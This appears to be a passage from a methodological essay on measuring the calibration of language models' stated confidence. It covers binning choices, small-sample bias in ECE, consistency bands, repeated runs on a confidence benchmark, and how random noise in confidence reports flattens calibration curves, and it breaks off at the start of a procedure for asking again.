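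When a model states its confidence in round numbers, its answers cluster at a few values, and the smoothed curve between them covers confidences the model never stated. A large cluster can also distort the curve at a smaller one nearby. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 50 answers at 0.80, of which 80% are right, and 450 at 0.90, of which 90% are right. With a bandwidth of 0.05, each answer at 0.90 gets only 14% of the full weight at 0.80, but there are nine times as many of them, so together they outweigh the answers stated at 0.80. The curve's height at 0.80 is therefore 0.855, which makes the model look underconfident by more than five percentage points.

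Smoothing can make even a single spike of perfectly calibrated predictions look miscalibrated. If a model always states 0.5 and is right half the time, its smoothed curve is a horizontal line that meets the diagonal only at 0.5. Błasiok and Nakkiran point out that measuring the error from this plot would give about 0.8σ instead of zero. Their smooth ECE avoids this by smoothing the differences yᵢ − pᵢ, which cancel at the spike. They consider separate bins for each value a very reasonable choice for forecasters who use only a few probabilities, such as Finnish rain forecasters who stick to multiples of 10%.

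### What to use for round-number reports

A good default for stated confidence is to plot one point at each common value and show the number of answers beside it or in a histogram below. Rare values can share a point with their neighbours, plotted at the group's average confidence. The researcher should choose which values to merge from the counts alone, before looking at the accuracies, because otherwise it is easy to hide an inconvenient point by merging it with others.

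Scale AI left out bins with fewer than 30 responses when it plotted models' calibration on grade-school maths problems. This makes the plot tidier, but without the counts readers can't tell how many answers are missing. The same plot omits two OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, because they tend to state 100% for every answer. One point for each, at a confidence of 1.00 and an accuracy of about 0.96, would have described their calibration almost completely.

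Researchers should then check their conclusions under a second binning that groups the values differently. If a model states only multiples of 5, ten equal-width bins that include their lower edges will combine common values, whereas twenty bins that include their upper edges still leave nearly every value in its own bin. Researchers should expect a lower ECE from the coarser bins, which is not a concern in itself. They should look at whether the gaps keep their direction and whether the models or methods stay in the same order.

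*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares the published confidence scores of a model called Laya with two corrected versions under five binning rules. The published scores had the highest ECE under every rule, ranging from 0.133 to 0.156, so the conclusion that the corrections help holds for all five. The choice between the two corrections is less clear. One had an ECE 0.035 lower than the other with ten equal-width bins, but only 0.014 lower with ten equal-count bins.

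One of Dai and Wang's results depends much more on the binning. They recommend asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, partly because it lowers the ECE, but most of the apparent gain on MMLU disappears when the bins change. With ten equal-width bins, the shorter scale lowered GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.082 to 0.054 and LLaMA-4-Maverick's from 0.115 to 0.082. With ten equal-count bins, GPT-5.2's ECE fell only from 0.051 to 0.048 and LLaMA-4-Maverick's from 0.078 to 0.075. The shorter scale may still have other advantages, since it did better on a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which doesn't use these bins.

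## Allowing for the number of answers

How far a point can fall from the diagonal by chance depends mostly on how many answers it represents. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 95% confidence for each of 20 answers. On average it gets 19 right, but about 7.5% of the time it gets 17 or fewer, for an accuracy of 85% or lower. The point can't land as far above the diagonal, because 20 out of 20 is only five percentage points above it.

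If a calibrated model states confidence c for n answers, the share correct has a standard deviation of

√(c(1 − c)/n)

With 20 answers, the standard error of the accuracy is 0.049 at a confidence of 95% and 0.112 at 50%. Halving it takes four times as many answers. The Niamey rain forecasts of Dimitriadis and colleagues, whose curve looked different with 9, 10 and 11 bins, covered only 86 days. Ten bins hold fewer than nine of these forecasts each on average, so the curve was bound to be unstable.

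### Intervals for a point, bands for the curve

A confidence interval around a point shows which true accuracies could plausibly have produced it, and therefore how large the calibration error might be. To judge whether chance alone could explain the curve's distance from the diagonal, readers can use a consistency band, which surrounds the diagonal and shows where the points would usually fall if the model were perfectly calibrated.

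The textbook 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the observed accuracy, shrinks to nothing when every answer is correct. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, doesn't have this fault. For 20 correct answers out of 20 it runs from 0.84 to 1. Here are both ranges for the invented data set of 1,000 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share correct | Usual range if calibrated | Interval for true accuracy |
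|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.58 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.48–0.67 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 0.73 | 0.64–0.76 | 0.66–0.79 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 0.77 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.71–0.82 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 0.82 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.77–0.86 |
| 1.0 | 200 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.84–0.93 |

The three lower points are inside the band, so the apparent underconfidence at 0.5 and 0.7 could be due to chance. This doesn't show that the model is calibrated there, since its true accuracy at 0.5 could be as high as 0.67. At 0.9, chance is a poor explanation for the gap, and the interval for the overconfidence runs from 4 to 13 percentage points.

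A perfectly calibrated model is never wrong when it states 100%, so the band has no width at 1.0 and a single error puts the point outside it. This is too strict if the model rounds 99.5% up to 100%, but even then we would expect one error in 200, not 22. The band allows only for chance, so a faulty answer key could also push a point outside it.

When each stated value has its own point, the formula above gives the band directly. For curves that use wider bins, pooling or smoothing, researchers usually simulate it. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) sets out an algorithm that, for stated confidence, comes to this:

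1. Keep the stated confidences and set the real outcomes aside.
2. Draw a new outcome for each answer, making it correct with a probability equal to its stated confidence.
3. Draw the curve from these outcomes, using the same method as for the real curve.
4. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times. At each confidence, mark the heights that cut off the lowest and the highest 2.5% of the curves.

*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) describes a variant, credited to Bröcker and Smith, that begins each round by redrawing the confidences with replacement, so the band also allows for a different mix of confidences. To get a confidence band around the curve instead, Dimitriadis and colleagues draw the outcomes using the height of the fitted curve as the probability of a correct answer. In their simulations, 90% bands of both types contained what they should about 90% of the time or slightly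 more often.

These bands apply to each confidence separately. With ten independent points and 95% bands, a perfectly calibrated model will have at least one point outside its band about 40% of the time, so one point just beyond the edge is weak evidence of miscalibration. To test the whole curve at once, one can compute the ECE in every round of the same simulation and count how often it is at least as large as the model's actual ECE.

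### Why small samples inflate ECE

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero. In any bin, its measured accuracy is sometimes above its stated confidence and sometimes below, and over many samples these gaps average zero. But ECE averages the absolute sizes of the gaps, so gaps in different bins can't cancel.

The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations. If a calibrated model's N answers fall equally into B bins, the expected ECE is therefore roughly

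0.80 × √(B/N) × average of √(c(1 − c))

If answers are spread evenly over ten bins from 0 to 1, the last term is about 0.40, and the expected ECE is about 0.07 for 200 answers and 0.02 for 2,000. A model that mostly states high confidences has a lower baseline, because c(1 − c) is small near 1. For the invented data set, adding up the five levels separately gives a baseline of 0.018, well below the actual ECE of 0.066.

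One can't subtract this baseline from every score, because the bias shrinks as the true error grows. Take a bin whose measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the true gap is zero, the absolute measured gap averages 0.040. If the true gap is 0.10, it averages 0.101, because chance rarely reverses the gap's sign. Small samples therefore make well-calibrated models look worse while hardly changing the scores of poorly calibrated ones. Comparing one model's ECE on 200 questions with another's on 2,000 is unfair to the first.

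*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured how the number of items affects a language model's ECE by drawing random subsets of WinoBias, a set of sentences for testing gender bias. The mean ECE fell from 0.263 with 50 items to 0.240 with 500. This small-sample bias is modest because the model was far from calibrated. The standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008, but the second figure is too low because the full set has only 771 items, so subsets of 500 overlap heavily. With 500 fresh items each time, the standard deviation would be about 0.013.

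Using more bins increases the bias due to chance, but with fewer bins, real errors can cancel out within a bin. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, proved that this bias grows no faster than √(B/N), where B is the number of bins and N is the number of answers. For continuous scores and a smooth curve, they found that the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of answers, so it only about doubles when there are ten times as many answers.

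Roelofs and colleagues simulated how much data it takes to detect miscalibration. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect only calibration errors above 10%. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. They used a root-mean-square error and confidences spread over the whole scale, so the figures are only a rough guide for stated confidence.

### Correcting the estimate

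For squared errors the correction is simple. If a model's true accuracy at confidence s is a, and n answers give an observed accuracy â, then on average

(s − â)² = (s − a)² + a(1 − a)/n

The last term is the bias. Kumar and colleagues use a correction from weather forecasting, which estimates this term as â(1 − â)/(n − 1) and subtracts it at each level. In the invented data set, the weighted squared error is 0.0053 and the correction is 0.0009, which leaves 0.0045. The root-mean-square error is therefore 0.073 before the correction and 0.067 after it. If the data set had only 200 answers, with the same shares correct, the correction would be 0.0045, and chance alone would be enough to produce most of the apparent miscalibration.

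Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of answers needed is proportional to the number of bins for the uncorrected estimate, but to the square root of the number of bins for the corrected one. When they resampled an image classifier's results using 100 bins, the corrected estimate was much closer to the full-data value than the uncorrected one. With ten bins the results were mixed, although the correction avoided very bad estimates.

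ECE has no such simple formula, so they estimate its bias by simulation. They draw new accuracies around the observed ones, measure how much the ECE rises on average, and subtract that rise from the observed ECE. This lowers the invented data set's ECE only from 0.066 to 0.064. There is no proof that the method works, and it probably corrects too little for a well-calibrated model, because the simulation treats the observed gaps between confidence and accuracy as real.

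Roelofs and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which keeps adding equal-count bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. In simulations based on real image classifiers, this method had less bias than the subtraction method, but the subtraction method did better for perfectly calibrated models, so the choice between them depends on what one is trying to measure.

Ordinary ECE is biased because it uses the same answers to decide whether a model is over- or underconfident in a bin and to measure by how much, so every chance deviation counts as error. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) separate these steps in *V-ECE*. They learn the direction of the error from one part of the data, measure the gap in that direction on the rest, then rotate the parts. If the first part suggests overconfidence but the held-out answers show underconfidence, the gap counts as negative, so the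 gaps average zero for a calibrated model.

When the method gets a direction wrong, it underestimates the error, so its result is on average at or below the true calibration error. Berta and colleagues also proved that no unbiased estimator exists, even in the simplest case. In their tests on data with known errors, their method was among the most accurate of 17. For a model that uses only a few confidence values, a simple version needs no special software. It takes the direction at each value from half of the questions, measures the gaps on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results.

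A corrected estimate still needs a confidence interval. This is usually computed with the bootstrap, which redraws the answers with replacement many times and measures how much the estimate varies. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, tested the bootstrap on simulated sets of 100 answers. When the true error was small, its 90% intervals contained that error much less than 90% of the time. This happens because calibration error can't fall below zero, and its estimate has a different distribution near that limit. The interval they propose allows for this and contained the true error about 90% of the time.

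They then applied it to four open models that stated their confidence on 100 business ethics questions. With 20 bins, the ordinary ECEs were 37.3%, 13.9%, 9.0% and 7.2%, but only the first model was significantly miscalibrated. For comparison, a perfectly calibrated model that gave 20 answers each at 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100% would have an average ECE of about 4.5%.

The other three models may still be miscalibrated. With 100 questions, the test can miss a sizeable error, and its formula assumes that confidences are spread over the whole range. If the models mostly stated 80% or more, results would vary less by chance than the formula allows, so the test was too lenient. Simulating outcomes from the models' stated confidences would avoid this assumption.

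### Repeated runs of the same questions

All of these calculations treat the answers as independent. Researchers often ask each question several times, and a model that misunderstands a question in one run will probably misunderstand it in the next. Three runs of 200 questions give 600 responses but not 600 independent tests. With k runs per question and a correlation ρ between the outcomes of different runs, the effective number of answers is

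number of responses / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If every outcome repeats exactly (ρ = 1), 600 responses carry only as much information as 200 independent ones. Treating all 600 as independent would make every interval too narrow by a factor of √3, about 1.7.

The remedy is to resample by question. Each round of the bootstrap draws 200 questions with replacement and keeps all the responses to each. To compare two models, each round uses the same questions for both and recomputes the difference, which also removes the variation from questions that are hard for both. If several questions share a passage, the bootstrap should draw passages instead. Resampling by question works well for accuracy, the mean gap and the Brier score, but it does not correct the bias in ECE.

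A consistency band needs a similar change. One way is to draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each question and count each response to that question as correct if the number is below the response's stated confidence. This assumes the runs are as dependent as possible, so the band may be somewhat too wide.

ConfidenceBench, the July 2026 benchmark of ffrench-Constant and colleagues, has just this design, because each model answered its 200 private questions three times. There are 50 questions each on spatial reasoning, precise calculation, looking up words in known texts, and facts that a model can't know. A human volunteer answered them all once, with internet access and one minute per question. These are some of the results, with the standard deviation between runs after the ± sign:

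| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 ± 0.006 | 0.760 ± 0.018 | 0.069 ± 0.009 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.103 ± 0.012 | 0.827 ± 0.008 | 0.086 ± 0.019 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 0.705 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 ± 0.006 | 0.766 ± 0.022 | 0.067 ± 0.010 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 ± 0.003 | 0.708 ± 0.006 | 0.110 ± 0.007 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 ± 0.005 | 0.673 ± 0.008 | 0.124 ± 0.013 |
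| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 ± 0.017 | 0.553 ± 0.003 | 0.344 ± 0.023 |

The ± figures show how much the scores change when a model answers the same questions again. A general claim about a model depends instead on how much the scores would change with 200 other questions of the same sort, which the ± figures don't measure. Claude Opus 4.5 had exactly the same accuracy in all three runs, but its accuracy could still be different on another 200 questions.

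The published figures give a rough estimate of ρ. If the runs were independent, a typical model's accuracy would vary between them with a standard deviation of about 0.032. For the fifteen models, the actual standard deviation between runs was about 0.015. The variance was therefore only about a fifth of what independent runs would produce, so ρ was a little under 0.8. The 600 responses carried about as much information as 230 independent answers.

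This makes some comparisons on the leaderboard uncertain. Claude Opus 4.1 scored slightly worse than the 0.1875 expected from honest blind guessing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly better. The choice of questions could give such a Brier score a standard error of up to 0.028, so a new set of questions might easily put each model on the other side of 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score is much too high for a new set to bring it below 0.1875.

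The lowest ECEs are also hard to interpret. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model stated 25% on 50 questions and 98% on 100, and spread the remaining 50 over five bins in between. Its expected ECE for a single run would be about 0.05. Chance could therefore account for much of GPT-5 Standard's 0.067 and all of the volunteer's 0.053. Averaging the ECE over three runs doesn't remove the upward bias, because each run has the same bias.

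### What the unknowable questions can show

On the 50 unknowable questions, strong models tended to state 25% confidence but were right far more often than that. However, ffrench-Constant and colleagues elsewhere describe the best models' underconfidence on these questions as modest.

Blind guessing on 50 four-option questions gives 12.5 correct answers on average, and between 7 and 18 (14% to 36%) about 95% of the time. A model that got 17 right would score 34%, nine points above its stated confidence of 25%, and could still have been guessing. With fifteen models, it is more likely that at least one will score well by luck, but their scores are not independent. If several models share a habit, such as picking the most ordinary colour, they will be lucky or unlucky together.

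Chance probably doesn't explain the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was right on 82.7% of all 200 questions, or about 165. Even if it got all 150 of the knowable questions right, it must also have got at least 31% of the 50 unknowable ones right, or about 15. If it was right on 95% of the knowable questions, which is still generous, it got about 23 of the unknowable ones right. Blind guessing would do that well about once in a thousand tries.

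The more likely explanation is that some of the questions were guessable. One person wrote them all, and their wrong answers may differ from the right ones in ways a model can detect. General knowledge could also help, since someone who has never seen a particular kiosk in Madrid may still know which colours are common for kiosks there. Either kind of clue raises the true chance of being right above 25%, so the model really is underconfident on these questions. But the result wouldn't apply to questions without such clues, where 25% confidence would be exactly right.

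The human volunteer got 14 of the 50 questions right (28%), which is only weak evidence that there were no clues to find. The volunteer's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 42%, and a person with a minute per question may miss clues that a model uses.

A better check would be to show models the answer options without the question. If they picked the right option more than a quarter of the time, the wording of the options would contain clues to the answer. Researchers could also write four options for an event that hasn't happened yet and let a lottery decide which one comes true. No clue could then help, and a model that stated 25% should be right a quarter of the time. Either test would need more than 50 questions, since it takes about 160 to have an 80% chance of telling a true accuracy of 35% from blind guessing.

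## What noise in the reports does to the curve

Chance affects which answers turn out right, but a larger sample reduces its influence on the curve. Stated confidence can also vary at random. A model may state 0.75 the first time it is asked about an answer and 0.85 the second time. This variation makes the curve flatter than the diagonal even if the model's estimates are right on average. A larger sample shows the flattened curve more precisely but doesn't correct it.

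### Why noise flattens the curve

Suppose a model's underlying estimates are perfectly calibrated, and that they are 0.7 for 200 answers, 0.8 for 100 and 0.9 for 40. At each level, a quarter of the reports come out 0.1 too high, a quarter come out 0.1 too low, and the rest match the estimate. The 110 answers stated at 0.8 then include 50 with an estimate of 0.7, 50 with an estimate of 0.8 and 10 with an estimate of 0.9. On average 35 + 40 + 9 = 84 of them are right, or 76%, so the model looks overconfident at 0.8. Reports are as likely to be too high as too low, but the model has more answers at 0.7 than at 0.9, so more of the reports of 0.8 are overstatements than understatements.

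The general model is

c = t + e

where c is the stated confidence, t is the underlying estimate and e is noise with a mean of zero. The underlying estimate is the average confidence the model would state for the same answer over many repetitions. Assume that it is calibrated, so that P(correct | t) = t, and that the noise is independent both of t and of whether the answer is right. Then

P(correct | c) = E[P(correct | t, c) | c] = E[P(correct | t) | c] = E(t | c)

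The first step averages over the underlying estimates t that could produce a report of c. The second drops c, because the report adds only noise once t is known, and the third uses the fact that t is calibrated. So the curve's height at c is the average underlying estimate among answers with stated confidence c.

If t and e both follow a normal distribution, this average lies on a straight line:

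E(t | c) = μ + L(c − μ)

L = cov(t, c)/var(c) = var(t)/(var(t) + var(e))

Here μ is the mean of the underlying estimates, which is also the mean stated confidence. The covariance equals var(t) because the noise is independent of t. With other distributions the curve may bend, and the formula then gives the best-fitting straight line. Medical researchers have the same problem when they relate disease to an imprecise measurement of a patient's exposure. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* calls the same fraction the reliability ratio.

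If the underlying estimates have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.12, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.08, the variances are 0.0144 and 0.0064, so L = 0.0144/0.0208 = 0.69. Answers stated at 0.80 are right about 74% of the time (0.60 + 0.69 × 0.20), and those stated at 0.40 are right about 46% of the time. The mean gap is zero, but the ECE is about 0.035 however many answers the researcher collects.

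The slope depends on how large the noise is relative to the spread of the estimates. If the standard deviation of the estimates were 0.05 instead of 0.12, the same noise would lower L to 0.28. Modest noise can therefore make the curve nearly flat on a benchmark where the model is about equally sure of every answer.

Noise of this kind tilts the curve around the mean stated confidence but doesn't shift it up or down. In the invented data set of 1,000 answers, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.58, which noise with a standard deviation of about 0.095 could produce. But something else must have caused the average overconfidence of 0.038, which is about three standard errors from zero and makes the curve cross the diagonal near 0.75 instead of at the mean stated confidence of 0.82.

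Noise can also hide a bend in the curve. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* notes that errors of this type make a curved relationship look more linear. If a model's underlying estimates were accurate up to 0.5 and too high above that, noise in the reports would make the sharp bend at 0.5 look gradual.

### The same answers grouped the other way

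This problem led psychologists to contradictory conclusions. Researchers studying how people revise their opinions used tasks with a known correct probability, grouped the judgments by that probability and averaged the probabilities people had stated. The averages were too close to the middle of the scale, which looked like underconfidence. Calibration researchers grouped judgments by stated confidence instead and concluded that people were overconfident.

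Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and found both overconfidence and underconfidence in the same data, depending on how they grouped it. They then reproduced both with a model that adds random error to true judgments. The table shows how this can happen with 300 invented answers, grouped in rows by their true probability of being right and in columns by stated confidence.

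| | Stated 0.5 | Stated 0.7 | Stated 0.9 | Average stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability 0.5 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0.56 |
| True probability 0.7 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0.70 |
| True probability 0.9 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 0.84 |
| Share correct | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.84 | |

In the last column of counts, the answers stated at 0.9 are right only 84% of the time, which suggests overconfidence. In the last row of counts, the answers with a true probability of 0.9 have an average stated confidence of only 0.84, which suggests underconfidence. Average confidence and overall accuracy are both 0.70.

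The model c = t + e explains only half of this. If the noise averages zero at every level of t, then the average report at each true probability is correct, and grouping by true probability shows no underconfidence. The table does show it, because 0.9 is the highest confidence in use and errors there can only lower the report. *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) uses a more general version of the 1994 model, in which noise needn't simply add to the estimate. One of its assumptions is that the expected report is regressive, meaning closer to the middle of the scale than the underlying confidence.

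Noise can have this effect well before a report reaches the end of the scale. Suppose the noise is added to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. A confidence of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.2. Adding 1 gives a confidence of 0.96, and subtracting 1 gives 0.77. The two errors are the same size in log-odds, but the average of the two reports is 0.86, below the original 0.90.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, describe another mechanism. A person estimates a probability by counting remembered cases, but misreads each case with probability d. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is

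P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP

With d = 0.1, the average estimate is 0.82 for an event with probability 0.9 and 0.26 for one with probability 0.2. Repeating the question wouldn't remove the error, because the average itself is too close to 0.5. Costello and Watts tested the idea with combinations of estimates in which the pull toward 0.5 should cancel out, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which is zero in probability theory. In two experiments, these combinations averaged very close to zero, even though people's individual estimates were biased. This is good evidence that some kind of noise produced the bias, though it doesn't show that people count cases in memory.

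In a more recent experiment on people, researchers could calculate the ideal confidence for each ambiguous sequence of stimuli. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* reports that participants' confidence varied around the ideal with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. The fitted line put the average report at 55% when the ideal was 50%, and it rose by only 0.78 points for each point of ideal confidence. If the scale ran from 50% to 100%, as is usual for a choice between two options, noise of that size could account for much of the high starting point and shallow slope. With normally distributed errors, and with reports that would fall outside the scale moved to its nearest end, the average report would be about 55% when the ideal was 50% and about 95% when it was 100%.

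### Noise in the report and noise in the evidence

Noise can also enter before the model forms its estimate. Suppose each answer has a true probability of being right, and the model sees only an imprecise indication of it. A sensible forecaster allows for this. If the evidence points to 0.80 but the average is 0.60, some of the difference is probably error, so the best estimate lies between the two. With the same standard deviations as before, 0.12 for the true probabilities and 0.08 for the error in the evidence, the best estimate is 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.20 = 0.74. If the model reports exactly that, the results are the mirror image of those for noisy reports:

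| | Noise added to the report | Noisy evidence, sensible estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct when stated confidence is 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Share correct when stated confidence is 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Average stated confidence when true probability is 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Average stated confidence when true probability is 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Usual calibration curve | Flatter than the diagonal | On the diagonal |
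| Averages when grouped by true probability | Right | Pulled toward the mean |

In the right-hand column, the model's estimates are as good as its evidence allows, and its reports seem too cautious only when compared with the true probabilities. In the left-hand column, the reports lose some of the information in the model's estimates, and the calibration curve shows that loss.

Statisticians call these classical and Berkson errors. Measurements vary around the true value when the error is classical, while true values vary around the measurement when it is Berkson. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a study that had both. Researchers measured radon in people's homes, and these readings had classical errors. People without a reading were assigned the average for their area, which introduced Berkson error because their actual exposures varied around that average. *Shared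 Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* explains that classical error flattens the estimated relation between dose and illness, while Berkson error leaves its slope unbiased. Both make a real relation harder to detect.

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, used noisy evidence to explain how people judge their own test scores. Someone who has just finished a quiz has a prior expectation and a gut feeling about how it went. The gut feeling is right on average but imprecise, so a sensible estimate lies between the two. The weight on the prior expectation should be

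error variance of the gut feeling/(variance of scores + error variance of the gut feeling)

which is 1 − L in the notation above. (The weight printed in the article is larger than its own assumptions imply, but this doesn't affect the direction of its predictions.) People should therefore underestimate high scores and overestimate low ones.

To test this, Moore and Healy gave 82 participants 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. After each quiz, before learning their score, the participants assigned a probability to every possible score, and a proper scoring rule determined part of their pay. On easy quizzes, the average score was 8.86 and the average estimate was 8.64. The averages were 5.92 and 5.93 on medium quizzes, and 0.71 and 1.50 on hard ones.

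The results fit the theory, but the hard quizzes are a weak test of it. Someone who scored zero or one has little room to guess too low, so careless errors would also have raised the average estimate. Moore and Healy's predictions require only that estimates usually fall between prior expectations and the new evidence, and they don't claim that people apply probability theory exactly. They also compared scores across quizzes of different difficulty, which brings in the hard-easy effect, a separate problem for comparing calibration curves.

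A model can produce the same flattened curve by reporting good estimates with random error or by failing to discount noisy evidence. In the second case, if the evidence pointed to 0.80, the model would state 0.80 instead of discounting to 0.74, so its stated confidence would equal the true probability plus an error, as in the left-hand column. Repeating the question may separate the two cases, because random reporting errors would vary between repetitions, whereas a misleading clue in the question could raise the model's confidence every time.

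### Rounding and the ends of the scale

Language models usually state round numbers, which adds another error to the report. Rounding has little effect on the slope because the error is at most half a step. When a model rounds to the nearest 10%, the errors are spread between −0.05 and +0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.1/√12, or about 0.029. If the underlying estimates have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.12, the slope is about 0.95. Answers stated at 0.80 are then right 79% of the time, compared with 74% for the noise in the earlier example. Rounding to the nearest 5% gives a slope of about 0.99.

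A training experiment on GPT-4.1-mini is consistent with this. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) compares two versions of the model trained to state target confidences, one of them with a little random noise added to the targets. On a set of trivia questions, the version trained with noise used 81 different confidence values, while the other used 12. The noise made no measurable difference to calibration or to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

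These calculations assume that the model rounds to the nearest value. If it always rounded up to the next multiple of 10%, its reports would be too high by about five points on average, and the whole curve would shift below the diagonal. Even a model that rounds to the nearest 10% would overstate its confidence at the top of the scale, because it would state 1.0 for every estimate from 0.95 up. If its estimates were spread evenly over that range, its answers at 1.0 would be right 97.5% of the time.

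Larger errors also distort the curve at the ends of the scale, because reports can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose a model's underlying estimate is 0.95 for every answer, and 95% of its answers are right. Noise raises a random half of its reports by 0.10 and lowers the rest by 0.10. The low reports come out at 0.85. The high ones would be 1.05, so they are capped at 1.00. Answers at both levels are still right 95% of the time, so the point at 0.85 is ten percentage points above the diagonal and the point at 1.00 is five below it. The average stated confidence is 0.925, so the model looks underconfident overall but overconfident when it states 1.00.

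Near the top of the scale, then, noise does change the mean gap. It lowers the average report, so it can hide average overconfidence but can't create it. Near the bottom, it raises the average report. The effect near the top matters for models whose confidences cluster there, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's did in Dai and Wang's tests.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, measured how much of the usual human curve such noise could explain. They used almost 40,000 answers to two-option general-knowledge questions, each given with a confidence between 0.5 and 1.0. In their model, people have accurate underlying judgments, but random error disturbs the reports. Any value below 0.5 becomes 0.5, and any value above 1.0 becomes 1.0. They set the difficulty of the questions to match the observed accuracy and adjusted only the variance of the noise.

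The model fit best with a noise variance of 0.02 (a standard deviation of 0.14), and it reproduced both the curve and the distribution of reports with a typical error of 0.03. People were right more than half the time when they said 0.5 and sometimes wrong when they said 1.0. The curve rotated around a point near 0.75, the middle of the 0.5 to 1.0 scale. Noise was enough to produce this pattern, but the fit doesn't show that people's underlying judgments were accurate, because the model assumed they were.

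### The dispute over the word "artefact"

If random error can flatten a curve, the resulting overconfidence might be called a statistical artefact. Juslin and colleagues use "artefact" for effects that arise in the measurement, including errors in the reports. They consider a mismatch between confidence and accuracy more genuine if it would recur in new data, though they doubt that it must come from biased thinking. Ariely and colleagues make the weaker claim that error at least increases apparent overconfidence, whether or not it causes it.

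Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, rejected the idea that the same data can show both overconfidence and underconfidence. Whether average confidence exceeds overall accuracy doesn't depend on how the researcher groups the answers. They argued that if two analyses give conflicting results, the researcher has used an unsuitable measure, such as the slope of a fitted line.

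Their own experiment produced a gap between confidence and accuracy that noise can't easily explain. Students predicted how other students had answered questions about themselves, with an average confidence of 72.1% and an accuracy of 59.6%. Noise that averages zero would leave no gap. But the scale started at 50% and accuracy was close to that, so errors that lean upward could create some of the gap. Their model predicts a gap of about four points at that accuracy if there is as much noise as Juslin and colleagues estimated. That leaves more than eight of the 12.5 points unexplained.

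The mean gap between stated confidence and accuracy shows whether a model is overconfident on average. But overconfidence at some confidence levels cancels underconfidence at others, so the slope of the curve still matters to a user who acts on a stated 0.9.

Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in judgment*, objected that those who called overconfidence a regression effect meant something different by the word from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. Ariely and colleagues replied by separating two meanings. They used "overconfidence" for judgments that are too extreme, so that statements rated very likely are true less often than stated and those rated very unlikely are true more often. When the whole curve lies below the diagonal, people rate statements as too likely to be true at every level, which they called a bias toward calling things true. They argued that the distinction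 matters if the two patterns have different causes.

The reply makes sense when a model rates a list of statements that other people wrote, but it is less convincing when the model rates its own answers. The statement is then "my answer is correct", and consistently rating it too highly is what most people mean by overconfidence. Harvey's distinction is therefore worth keeping, whatever we call it. Mean-zero noise can make a model's reports too extreme, but it can't put the whole curve below the diagonal.

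A flattened curve is real miscalibration for anyone who relies on the stated confidence, whatever the cause. Brenner and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who tells a client she has a 99% chance of winning, when only 75% of the lawyer's forecasts at that level come true. Even if the lawyer's private estimates are sound, the client is relying on a number that is too high.

Suppose a user in the earlier example, where the slope is 0.69, accepts every answer with a stated confidence of 0.80 or above without checking it. These answers have an average stated confidence of about 0.87, so the user expects about 13% of them to be wrong, but about 22% are. The noise also raises the model's Brier score by var(e), or 0.0064.

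*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (2015), a blog post with the same title as the paper by Erev and colleagues, makes a similar point about a person's own beliefs. The beliefs someone holds most confidently are a selected group, and some are in it partly because of errors in reasoning. The post argues that this overconfidence is real from the person's standpoint but not inevitable, because people can correct for it systematically. In the example, if a model had an accurate measure of the noise in its initial estimates, it could state 0.74 instead of 0.80, and its curve would lie on the diagonal.

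Noise in the reports makes it harder to infer a model's underlying estimates from the curve. A model that is right 74% of the time when its stated confidence is 0.80 may have estimates that are too extreme, or it may have calibrated estimates with random errors added in the reports. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 is enough to produce this 6-point gap, but noise of 0.02 would account for only about half a point of it.

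## Measuring the noise and correcting for it

To measure how much a model's stated confidence in the same answer varies, researchers need to ask for it several times. They can then calculate how much this noise should flatten the calibration curve.

### Asking again about the same answer

1. Let the model answer each question once, and save the answer.
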